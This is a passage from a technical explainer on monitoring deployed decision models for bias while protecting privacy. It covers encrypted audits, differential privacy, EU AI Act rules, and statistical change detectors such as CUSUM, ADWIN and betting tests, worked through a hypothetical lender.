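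LinkedIn applies a similar idea to two of its own teams. The product team encrypts the results of the model it wants to test, using a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted data. The fairness team multiplies these encrypted results by each member's BISG probabilities and adds them up. The product team then decrypts the totals. Neither team sees a person's identity, estimated race and results together, and both delete the individual records afterwards. Osoba and colleagues say testing this system cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary one.

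LinkedIn has used it on two ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial bias. LinkedIn's test is lenient, though, because it reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. The lender's intervals would be 56.6% to 63.4% for group A and 43.1% to 56.9% for group B. They overlap slightly, so the lender would pass, even though a direct test of the difference shows that it is unlikely to be due to chance. LinkedIn's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the BISG estimates.

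### The cost of noise for small groups

Secure computation protects the inputs, but the result can still reveal information about an individual. If only one person from group B applies for a home improvement loan this week, the group's approval rate reveals the decision on that person. Comparing two reports that differ by one applicant can also reveal the decision on that applicant. LinkedIn's rules therefore set a minimum group size.

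Differential privacy addresses this risk by adding random noise to the result. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy. One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and at most 2.7 when ε is 1.

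Suppose the lender adds noise to its weekly counts of approvals and refusals. The table compares the typical error this causes in a group's approval rate with the chance variation already in that rate, assuming the true rate is 50%.

| Applicants in the group | Chance variation | Added noise, ε = 1 | Added noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
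| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Larger than the counts |

For a group of 200, an epsilon of 1 adds almost no error, while 0.1 makes the total error about 1.7 times as large. As a group shrinks, the noise grows faster than chance variation does. *Access Denied* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated audits. With 1,000 people, auditors needed an epsilon of about 0.5 for reliable results, but with more than 5,000, an epsilon of 0.05 was enough.

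Noise can also create a false disparity. If two groups have equal approval rates, random errors will push the measured rates apart, and a monitor that records only the size of the gap will report a disparity. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a review of Meta's BISG-based check on housing advertisements, found that noise raised the average disparity in synthetic data from 5.0% to 6.7%. A monitor should therefore widen its margin of error to allow for the noise. It also has to limit how many results it publishes, because each weekly report adds to the privacy loss.

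LinkedIn adds its noise earlier, by changing about 5% of the survey answers to a different category before using them. This corresponds to an epsilon of 4.5, or a factor of 90, which is weak protection on its own. LinkedIn relies mainly on encryption, deletion and its rules on group size.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act gives organisations a legal basis for using special categories of data to look for bias. Originally, Article 10(5) provided this only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI systems (deployers).

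A deployer may use the data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and state-of-the-art measures protect security and privacy.
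- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

Whether this exception covers continuous monitoring depends on who is doing it. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a still refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data. Before the text was final, He and colleagues concluded that the exception didn't cover monitoring a system's outputs after release. The paragraph on deployers doesn't refer to those rules, and it specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. A European lender using a credit-scoring model therefore has a good argument that it may monitor its own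 decisions, while the company that built the model has a weaker one. No court appears to have settled the question.

The conditions are also hard to apply to permanent monitoring. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving an outside research centre the raw data under Article 4a, so a third party would still need people's consent under the GDPR. The article leaves unclear whether holding an unreadable secret share counts as access. A lender also can't easily tell when it has finished correcting bias, so it should set a fixed retention period. It can't avoid the rules by inferring sensitive characteristics from other data, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic are sensitive too.

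Data protection authorities listed this change among their concerns about the original proposal, as Mondaq reported. Parliament and the Council then raised the test from "necessary" to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the law made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users of AI. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. A lender could take the permission as a reason to collect more data and still do little about what it finds.

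### The monitor's own logs

Even lawful monitoring can build up a dangerous store of personal data. To track the approval gap, the lender needs only the weekly number of approvals and refusals in each of the two groups. It can keep these counts for years at little risk if the groups are large enough. It needs names, addresses and estimated groups only while it calculates the counts.

If the lender deletes group data straight away, it won't have them a year later, when it learns who repaid and wants to compare true positive rates. It could repeat the BISG estimate from the application, which Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep for 25 months. A lender that relies on people's own answers could keep them as secret shares until the repayment data arrive.

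Investigators also need to see individual cases when an alarm goes off. The lender can store these separately under code numbers, let only a few people link them to names, and record each time someone does. From December 2027, the AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems such as credit scoring to keep automatic logs for at least six months. This requirement doesn't justify storing everyone's ethnic origin with the logs.

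Monitoring software doesn't always provide formal privacy guarantees for the people it monitors. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can express demographic parity as a one-line rule and plot the gap between groups as decisions arrive, but it leaves such guarantees to future work.

### Studying conversations in aggregate

Chatbot logs are harder to minimise, because personal details can appear anywhere in the text. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying conversations with its model Claude without having staff read them. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each. The system discards clusters that represent too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.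 In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find groups of accounts working together to produce spam.

Clio's protections depend on a model following instructions and on a minimum cluster size, so they don't put a mathematical limit on what a description could reveal. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, which sets such a limit through differential privacy. It adds noise when it forms clusters and chooses keywords, and a model then writes each description from the keywords without access to the conversations. The descriptions are less detailed as a result, especially for rare topics. OpenAI took a simpler approach in its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Software classified the messages, and no researcher read them.

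All of these methods detect common patterns better than isolated events. An operator could use them to notice that many people are asking a chatbot about their medical records. But if the chatbot reveals one patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the minimum cluster size that protects users' privacy would also hide the leak.

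## Detecting bias with windows and cumulative sums

Chance alone typically moves the weekly gap by about 0.04, nearly as much as the tolerance of 0.05, so the lender has to decide which high figures reflect a real change in the model's decisions.

### Testing each window separately

The simplest detector calculates the gap separately in each window and tests the result. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in SageMaker Clarify, a tool that checks customers' models for bias. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, a customer accepts gaps between −0.1 and 0.1, and Clarify checks the gap every two days. Two days of decisions may be too few for a reliable figure, so Clarify resamples them many times (bootstrapping) to estimate how much the gap varies by chance. It then calculates a confidence interval and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the accepted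 range.

If the lender used this test with its own tolerance and a 95% interval, only a measured gap of about 0.13 or more would set off an alarm. With a true gap of 0.10, the alarm would take four weeks on average, and about one time in ten it would take more than eight. The test is slow because it ignores earlier windows, even though four consecutive weeks with a gap near 0.10 are much stronger evidence than one.

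AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, although existing customers can continue to use it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. It has also closed Model Monitor, the service that schedules the bias checks, to new customers. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs them to open-source code for calculating each group's approval and error rates. Its instructions for bias monitoring are to set a limit and send an alert when the gap between groups crosses it, but they don't include a confidence interval. At the lender, this method would raise a false alarm in about one in ten fair weeks.

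### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the lender instead tests every week whether the gap differs from zero, at the usual 5% level. In any one fair week, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Over a year of 52 independent, fair weeks, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

If the lender ran the same test on ten products, it would get about 26 false alarms a year.

Clarify's accepted range gives some protection against false alarms. If the two groups' true approval rates are equal, the measured gap against group B will reach 0.13 by chance only about once in 34 years. But if the true gap is exactly 0.05, the largest the lender tolerates, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5% a week and 73% over a year.

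The lender could make each test stricter. A weekly level of 0.1% would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%. It would also reduce the weekly chance of finding a true gap of 0.10 from 72% to 24%.

### Adding up small excesses

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a way to inspect production continuously. It keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds a limit. For the lender, the total after week t is:

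Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − L − k)

Here gₜ is the gap measured that week, L is the tolerance and k is the slack, a small extra allowance that keeps minor excesses from accumulating. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes the alarm level, h. The lender uses a tolerance of 0.05, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10, so each week it subtracts 0.06 from the measured gap and adds the result to the total.

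If the measured gap is 0.10 every week, the total rises by 0.04 a week, to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, and the alarm goes off in the third week. Real measurements vary more, as in this example:

| Week | Measured gap | Gap minus 0.06 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
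| 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have set off the interval test, which needs a gap of about 0.13. The total was last at zero in week 1, which suggests that the change began around week 2, so an investigator can look first at decisions from around that time.

The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a year of fair decisions would build up a large negative total that a later violation would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm. The formula detects only gaps that disadvantage group B, so a lender that also wants to protect group A needs a second total with the groups reversed.

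Because of the slack, a steady gap of 0.055 lowers the total on average, even though it is a violation. The monitor would therefore take a long time to report it and could not distinguish it from noise.

### Average run length and detection delay

Statisticians describe a CUSUM by its detection delay and its average run length, the expected number of windows before a false alarm. Either figure alone can mislead, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has an infinite run length, and one that raises an alarm every week has almost no delay.

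The table gives approximate averages for the lender, in weeks. The false-alarm figures are for a true gap of exactly 0.05, the hardest case still within the lender's tolerance.

| Detector | Run length, true gap 0.05 | Delay, true gap 0.08 | Delay, true gap 0.10 | Delay, true gap 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly interval test | 40 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| CUSUM, alarm level 0.10 | 29 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| CUSUM, alarm level 0.20 | 155 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

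The CUSUM helps most with modest violations. Only part of its advantage at the lower alarm level comes from accepting more false alarms. Raising the level to about 0.12 would give it the same run length as the interval test, and it would still find a gap of 0.08 in about six weeks instead of nine. For a gap of 0.20, a single week's data is nearly always enough, so adding up earlier weeks brings no benefit.

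Doubling the alarm level makes false alarms about five times rarer but roughly doubles the delay. At a gap of 0.10, group B loses about 20 approvals for each week of delay, while each false alarm takes up staff time and makes staff trust the monitor less. The lender has to decide which matters more, because statistics alone can't settle that.

A false alarm can also come well before the average run length. If that average is 29 weeks, the chance of a false alarm within the first ten weeks is roughly one in four.

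### A fixed limit or a baseline

The lender's CUSUM measures deviations from a fixed tolerance. Narla (2026) tested a similar monitor in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, with the same slack and alarm level but a tolerance of 0.1. He applied an automatic fairness correction to 21 combinations of model and dataset, using public data on subjects ranging from criminal justice to school grades. He then simulated a decline in which each gap moved 60% of the way back to its uncorrected size.

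The monitor flagged nine of the 21 within two observations, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight observations into the decline and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to nearly 0.13, but at that size it added only about 0.02 per observation to the running total, and the simulation ended before the total reached the alarm level. Narla chose the size and shape of every decline, so the experiment shows how the monitor responds to a known change, not how often real models deteriorate.

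A CUSUM can also subtract a baseline, the average gap during a reference period, instead of a tolerance, so that it reports only when the gap gets worse. This is useful when nobody has agreed how large a gap is acceptable, or when the operator already knows about a gap and wants to make sure it doesn't grow. But this method would have missed the nine models that Narla's monitor flagged at once, because their large gaps would have been the baseline.

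### Why one alarm level does not suit every population

*KAISEN*, published in July 2026, tested a baseline CUSUM on synthetic patients. Each of its 48 runs combined one of 16 diseases with one of three randomly generated populations. The monitor compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, with commercially insured patients. In each window of 1,200 patients, it measured the equalized-odds difference, which is the gap between the two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

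The simulation ran for 40 windows, and the first eight set the baseline. From window 20, it increasingly suppressed correct detections in the disadvantaged group. The alarm level was a multiple of the standard deviation of the baseline gaps.

| Alarm level, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length, in windows |
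|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Raising the level from 4 to 8 removed four fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections. But alarms came later at the highest level, after the model had scored about 3,400 patients on average, compared with about 1,800 at the lowest. These averages leave out the shifts that the monitor missed, so they make the stricter levels look faster than they are. In a smaller trial with six runs, the highest level produced no false alarms, but the average delay was 5.25 windows, or 6,300 patients.

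The averages also hide differences among the three populations. At a level of 6, all 27 false alarms came from one population. Another had seven of the eight missed shifts, and the monitor missed those seven at every level tested. A level that works well in one population could therefore produce many false alarms in another, or no alarm when a shift occurs.

The population with the missed shifts had the noisiest baseline. Its standard deviation averaged 0.054, compared with 0.048 in a population where the monitor worked well, so the rule set a higher alarm level for it, 0.33 instead of 0.29. The monitor was therefore least sensitive in the population where noise already made a shift hardest to detect. In the population with the false alarms, the baseline average was lower and varied more from disease to disease. When a monitor underestimates the normal gap, it counts part of that gap as excess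 in every ordinary window.

Eight windows are too few to prevent this. If each window's gap varies by about 0.05, the average of eight has a typical error of 0.05 ÷ √8, or 0.018, more than three times *KAISEN*'s slack of 0.005. A baseline that was 0.018 too low would add 0.013 to the total in an average window, and the total would reach 0.30 after about 23 windows with no change in the model. Reducing the error to the size of the slack would take about 100 baseline windows, or 120,000 patients. An operator with less data would need a larger slack, which would leave small shifts undetected.

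The three synthetic populations show that random variation alone can make an alarm level unreliable. Real populations also differ systematically, but populations from a single generator can't show how much hospitals differ. *KAISEN* recommends first choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, then setting the alarm level with data from the population where the model is used, and repeating this when the population changes.

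The fixed tolerance avoids the problem of a wrong baseline average, but the right alarm level still depends on how noisy the data are. For the whole of group B, an alarm level of 0.10 is about 2.6 times the weekly standard error, and false alarms are centuries apart if approval rates are equal. For a branch with only 20 group B applicants a week, the same level is less than one standard error, so the branch would have a false alarm about every ten weeks even if it treated both groups alike.

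### When the mix of patients changes

A CUSUM can track a model's overall performance instead of a gap. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* for a model that looks for suspicious findings in breast X-rays. They trained and tested it on 217,672 images from 20,128 people. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found, was 67.9% overall but 51.3% among white patients aged 80 or over.

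To simulate use over time, they drew 200 batches of 1,000 images from these data. The first 100 batches had roughly the original mix of patients. In the last 100, they raised the share of one poorly served group by 30 percentage points. The CUSUM tracked the model's sensitivity across all patients, with an alarm level of four standard deviations.

| Group whose share rose | False alarms | Delay, in batches |
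|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 1 | 1 |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 |

These delays are short, but the change was extreme. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients suddenly went from supplying less than 1% of the images to almost a third. Only 67 of their original images were positive, so the later batches reused the same few cases many times, and the group's lower sensitivity may have been due to chance. Kundu and colleagues also tuned the slack for these scenarios, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in a clinic.

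The model's performance for each group stayed the same throughout the simulation, and overall sensitivity fell because more patients came from a group it served badly. This kind of monitor can warn a hospital that its patients no longer resemble those the model was trained on, but it could easily miss a model that gets worse for a small group. If Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients kept their original share of the population and the model stopped finding any positive cases among them, overall sensitivity would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. A batch of 1,000 images contains only about 34 positive cases, so chance alone moves its measured sensitivity by about eight points. The hospital would need to track the group separately, over a much longer window, to detect that failure.

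### Input drift as an early sign

The breast-screening monitor relies on confirmed diagnoses, which can take months to arrive, but the hospital has its patients' ages immediately. Input drift is a change in the data a model receives, and a monitor can check for it without waiting for outcomes. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of numbers, such as applicants' incomes at launch and this month. At every income, it compares the share of applicants in each set who earn less than that amount, and it uses the largest difference as its measure of change.

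This early sign is most useful when the change has an obvious link to the model's decisions, such as a broken data feed or a new region with unfamiliar kinds of employment. The lender should test each group separately. If 30% of group B's employment records arrive blank, only 6% of all records are affected, because group B supplies a fifth of the applications. General-purpose settings can also miss such a fault. By default, one of AWS's replacements for Model Monitor sends an alert when more than 30% of a model's input fields have drifted, and a second replacement does so when more than 5% have. If the lender's model uses 40 fields, one broken field is 2.5% of them and triggers neither alert. The second replacement also lets users name critical fields that trigger an alert on their own, and employment would be a sensible choice.

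Input drift can also be a misleading sign of whether a model still works. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in what the inputs mean. A hospital might use a model developed with elderly patients on younger ones. If the same symptoms still indicate the same disease, the model may work as well as before, even though the inputs have drifted. New clinical guidelines, however, can change the correct diagnosis for patients whose recorded features look the same as before, and a monitor that tracks only the inputs would not detect this.

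The same can happen in lending. If the interest rate on variable-rate loans rises, borrowers with the same income and debts as last year's may default more often. If group B takes out more of these loans, the model's errors could become unequal between groups even though every input test passes. An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is still fair.

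### Letting the data set the window

With a fixed window, the operator has to guess how fast a change will happen, because a short window gives noisy estimates and a long one is slow to reveal the change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the length of the window to the data.

ADWIN adds each new observation to the window, then tests the ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it flags a change and discards the oldest data. It repeats this until no split shows a significant difference. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

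For observations between 0 and 1, the original method requires a difference between the two averages of more than:

ε = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ))

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of observations in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ sets the sensitivity. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

Suppose the lender records each group B approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, has a year of 10,400 decisions with a steady approval rate of 60%, and sets δ to 0.002. If the rate then drops to 50%, the newer part has 200 decisions after one week, and the averages would have to differ by 0.21 for ADWIN to react. The required difference falls to 0.107 after four weeks and 0.096 after five, so ADWIN would typically detect the drop of 0.10 in the fifth week. The lender's CUSUM detects it in about three weeks, but with ADWIN the lender doesn't have to choose a window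 length or estimate a baseline.

*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data* (2023) points out that ADWIN accepts any numerical input, while many other detectors need error rates and therefore true outcomes. ADWIN also needs little storage because it can keep sums and variances for blocks of observations instead of every value, as *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains. This suits a lender trying to hold as few individual records as possible, although the newest blocks may cover only one or two decisions.

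A change in one group's approval rate isn't necessarily a violation. If the lender tightened its standards and approvals fell equally in both groups, ADWIN would report a change in group B even though the gap had stayed at zero. It would also report an improvement. Once it has discarded the old decisions, a 50% approval rate becomes its baseline, so it raises no further alarm even if nobody has corrected the model. To check for a violation, the lender would have to run ADWIN on both groups, calculate the gap from the decisions left in each window and compare that gap with the tolerance. The shortened window can also help with recalibrating the model, because it contains mostly data from after the change. Guan and colleagues describe a medical monitor that uses such a window to select recent, stable data for this purpose.

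Bifet and Gavaldà proved that if the average hasn't changed, the probability that ADWIN wrongly cuts the window at any one step is at most δ. Each of group B's decisions is a step, so with a δ of 0.002, this guarantee allows an average of up to about 21 wrong cuts over a year of 10,400 decisions. The real number is usually far lower because the formula is conservative. But a lender that wants to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, however long it monitors, needs a guarantee that covers all steps together.

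## Detecting bias with tests that stay valid at every moment

Such a guarantee can come from treating the monitor as a gambler. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who bets that a model is unfair. She starts with wealth of 1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a bet, λ. After the pair her wealth becomes:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ × (Aₜ − Bₜ))

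Here Aₜ is 1 if the model approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and Bₜ is defined the same way for group B. If the sceptic always bets 0.2, her wealth rises by 20% when the model approves only the group A applicant, falls by 20% when it approves only the group B applicant, and otherwise stays the same.

Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. In 300 pairs, the model will approve only the group A applicant about 90 times and only the group B applicant about 60 times. The sceptic's wealth will then be about 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or 20. Group B supplies 200 applicants a week, so collecting 300 pairs takes about ten days.

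For these approval rates, 0.2 is the best fixed bet. A smaller bet earns less from each success, and a larger one loses too much when a pair goes against her. If she bet 0.4, her wealth would tend to shrink even though she is right about the model.

### Why the sceptic can check after every pair

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, the difference between the two decisions is zero on average. The sceptic's expected wealth after a pair then equals her wealth before it, whatever she bets and whatever happened earlier.

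Now suppose she stops betting once her wealth reaches 20. Stopping is the same as betting zero, so at any later date her expected wealth is still 1. Her wealth can't be negative. If she had more than a 5% chance of having reached 20, that alone would make her expected wealth greater than 0.05 × 20, or 1, which is impossible. The argument works equally well for a week or a decade, so under fairness:

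P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. A lender that sets α to 0.05 and raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Weekly tests at the usual 5% level would give the lender a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year.

The proof assumes that the sceptic fixes each bet before she sees the pair and that the two expected approval rates are equal at every step, though they may rise or fall together. It doesn't require large samples or a particular distribution of approvals.

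### Allowing for the tolerance

With enough data, this test will flag any lasting gap, however small. To tolerate a gap of 0.05, the sceptic subtracts it from each difference, so her wealth changes by a factor of 1 + λ × (Aₜ − Bₜ − 0.05). Chugg and colleagues also run a second bet with the groups reversed, to protect group A. Two bets give two chances of a false alarm, so the wealth from either one must reach 2/α, or 40, before the test flags a gap.

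This makes the test much slower. The true gap of 0.10 is only 0.05 above the tolerance, and the growth rate of wealth is roughly proportional to the square of that excess, so wealth grows about a quarter as fast as before. The best bet falls to about 0.1, and with a bet of 0.2 wealth would hardly grow. The sceptic now needs about 1,450 pairs, or just over seven weeks.

The lender can shorten this wait by using more of group A's data. It has four applicants from group A for each one from group B, so pairing them one to one leaves most of that data unused. When one group's decisions arrive faster, Chugg and colleagues bet on the average of that group's decisions. Comparing each group B applicant with the average of four from group A would cut the wait to about four and a half weeks. If the lender wanted to protect only group B, as its CUSUM does, the threshold would return to 20 and the wait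 would be just under four weeks.

| Detector | Typical delay, true gap 0.10 | False alarms, true gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm level 0.10 | 3 weeks | One every 29 weeks on average |
| CUSUM, alarm level 0.20 | 6 weeks | One every 155 weeks on average |
| Betting, single pairs, both directions | 7 weeks | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Betting, four to one, group B only | 4 weeks | At most a 5% chance, ever |

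If the gap stays at exactly 0.05, the faster CUSUM has roughly an 80% chance of a false alarm within a year and is certain to have one eventually, while the betting test may never have one. The betting test's delays in the table are optimistic because they assume that the sceptic knows the best bet and that the violation begins on the first day. The test is also slow to detect smaller violations: at a gap of 0.08, the version with single pairs would take about 20 weeks, compared with five for the faster CUSUM.

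The CUSUM is probably the better choice if a false alarm takes up only an afternoon of an analyst's time. The betting test makes more sense if an alarm would lead the lender to suspend the model or report itself to a regulator.

Betting also works well for many tests at once. To monitor ten products in both directions, the lender would raise each threshold from 40 to 400. Because wealth grows exponentially, a product with the same number of applicants would take only about 60% longer to reach the higher threshold. In practice each product has fewer applicants, which delays detection more than the higher threshold does.

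### Learning what to bet

In practice, no one knows the gap in advance, and so no one knows the best bet. Chugg and colleagues set the bet with a standard learning rule called Online Newton Step. The bet starts at zero. After each pair, the rule moves it in the direction that would have earned more, in steps that shrink as evidence accumulates, and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule uses only past pairs, so the limit on false alarms still holds in the basic test without a tolerance.

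The published version with a tolerance needs a correction. It allows the learned bet to become negative, and a negative bet makes money whenever the gap is smaller than the tolerance. At a lender with no gap, the sceptic would learn to bet this way and probably raise a false alarm within months. Keeping the bet at zero or above restores the guarantee.

Learning also takes time. Chugg and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average wait, but for a gap of 0.10 and no tolerance that limit is about 100,000 pairs, or ten years of group B's applications. Real waits should be far shorter, but a lender that wants to know how quickly the test would find a violation will have to simulate it with its own data.

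### Experiments on credit, census and insurance data

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with the permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. In one version, they repeated the test on each new batch of data at the same significance level, as a careless analyst might. In the other, they halved the level with each new batch, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm within the limit.

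They trained models that violated equal opportunity on three datasets. The gap was 0.034 between borrowers with and without a university education in the credit data, and 0.09 between people with and without eyesight problems in the census data. In the synthetic insurance data, it was about 0.06 between men and women. For the credit and census data, they also made a fair version of each model by raising the predictions for the lower-scoring group until the averages matched. They ran each test 300 times on each version.

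Repeating the permutation test without a correction occasionally detected bias faster than betting, but only when it also flagged the fair model more than half the time. Halving the significance level fixed the false alarms but slowed the test. Betting stayed within its false alarm limit at every setting and was almost always the fastest method for a given rate of false alarms.

In another experiment with the census data, the model was fair for 400 steps and then became unfair. All the methods took longer to detect the gap. The betting method kept its guarantee, but the corrected permutation test now exceeded its false alarm limit in a noticeable share of cases. That test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is untrue when the model changes partway through.

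In the insurance experiment, Chugg and colleagues tested their method on data that didn't represent the population. They sampled people unevenly from four US regions, taking as many as 70% from one, and gave more weight to people from under-sampled regions. They also had to make the bets smaller so that a heavily weighted person couldn't push the sceptic's wealth below zero. This slowed the test, but it still beat permutation tests that used representative samples. A lender could use the same method if its staff reviewed more applications from some branches than from others.

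These experiments are good evidence against repeating one-off tests. They don't show that betting is better than a CUSUM, because Chugg and colleagues chose not to compare betting with other methods designed for continuous use.

### How a long fair period weakens the test

When the model is fair, the sceptic usually loses money, and her expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky sequences make her very rich. With a fixed bet of 0.2 and approval rates of 60%, her wealth would typically be about 0.05 after 300 pairs and less than 10⁻⁴⁰ after a year. If the model then began approving only 50% of group B, she would need about another year to win back her losses and reach 20. In the version with a tolerance and a fixed bet of 0.1, she would need about three years.

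A learned bet stays close to zero while the model is fair, so the sceptic loses much less. But by the end of the year the learning steps are tiny, so the bet grows slowly when the model changes. By a rough estimate, the lender's test with a tolerance would take about four months to detect the gap of 0.10, instead of seven weeks.

Chugg and colleagues say that a late change slows detection by at most a constant factor, which is true of the total time since monitoring began. But their proof allows the delay after the change to be as long as the fair period before it. The experiment with 400 fair steps was too short to show much of this problem, since 400 pairs is only two weeks of the lender's business.

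The simplest remedy is to restart the test regularly, resetting its wealth to 1. Each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so a lender that restarted every quarter could have up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could instead make each new test stricter than the last, but then each would take longer to detect bias.

E-detectors, which Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo introduced in 2022, handle restarts more smoothly. In one version, the sceptic receives a new stake of 1 every week and adds it to whatever she has left, so earlier losses can't hold her back for long. As long as the gap is within the tolerance, she can't expect to have more than the total she has received. If the alarm goes off when she holds 155, she must on average have received at least 155 stakes by then, so false alarms come at least 155 weeks apart on average.

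The e-detector replaces the lifetime guarantee with an average run length, as in a CUSUM. With the best bet and four group A applicants for each one from group B, it would take about six weeks to find a gap of 0.10, roughly as long as the stricter CUSUM, which also has an average run length of 155 weeks. For the CUSUM, that run length is an estimate that depends on how noisy the weekly gaps are, while for the e-detector it is a guaranteed minimum. The e-detector is probably the most useful form of betting for a lender that expects to run its monitor for years.

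### Reporting the size of the gap

A betting alarm shows that the gap is too large but not how large it is. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* also estimate the size of the gap. Henzinger and colleagues pair decisions from the two groups, average the differences and add a margin of error on each side to get a range for the gap.

The margin depends on which guarantee the lender wants. With a pointwise guarantee, the range on any one date has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap. With a uniform guarantee, there is at least a 95% chance that every range the monitor ever reports contains the true gap. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a pointwise monitor that runs forever is almost certain to be wrong at some time. A pointwise range is fine for a report on a date fixed in advance, but an alarm that can go off at any moment needs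 a uniform one.

After n pairs, the 95% margins are:

pointwise: √(2 × ln 40 ÷ n)

uniform: √(4.26 × (2 × ln(1.28 × ln 4n) + ln 40) ÷ n)

| Time at the lender | Pairs | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 200 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 13 weeks | 2,600 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 52 weeks | 10,400 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If the true gap is 0.10, the pointwise range will typically lie entirely above 0.05 after about 15 weeks, and the uniform range after about a year and a half. The betting test is much faster, partly because the formulas for both ranges assume the noisiest possible decisions, and the lender's decisions are less noisy.

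The monitors also assume a constant gap. If the lender's gap were zero for a year and then rose to 0.10, the average over the whole period would take another year to reach 0.05, even before allowing for the margin.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* deals with gaps that change over time, provided the monitor can work out the size of each change. In the main example, Henzinger and colleagues track the difference between two groups' average credit scores. A borrower gains one point for repaying, which raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N, and loses one point for defaulting. The monitor subtracts all the changes so far from each new observation to estimate the starting average, then adds them back to estimate the current one.

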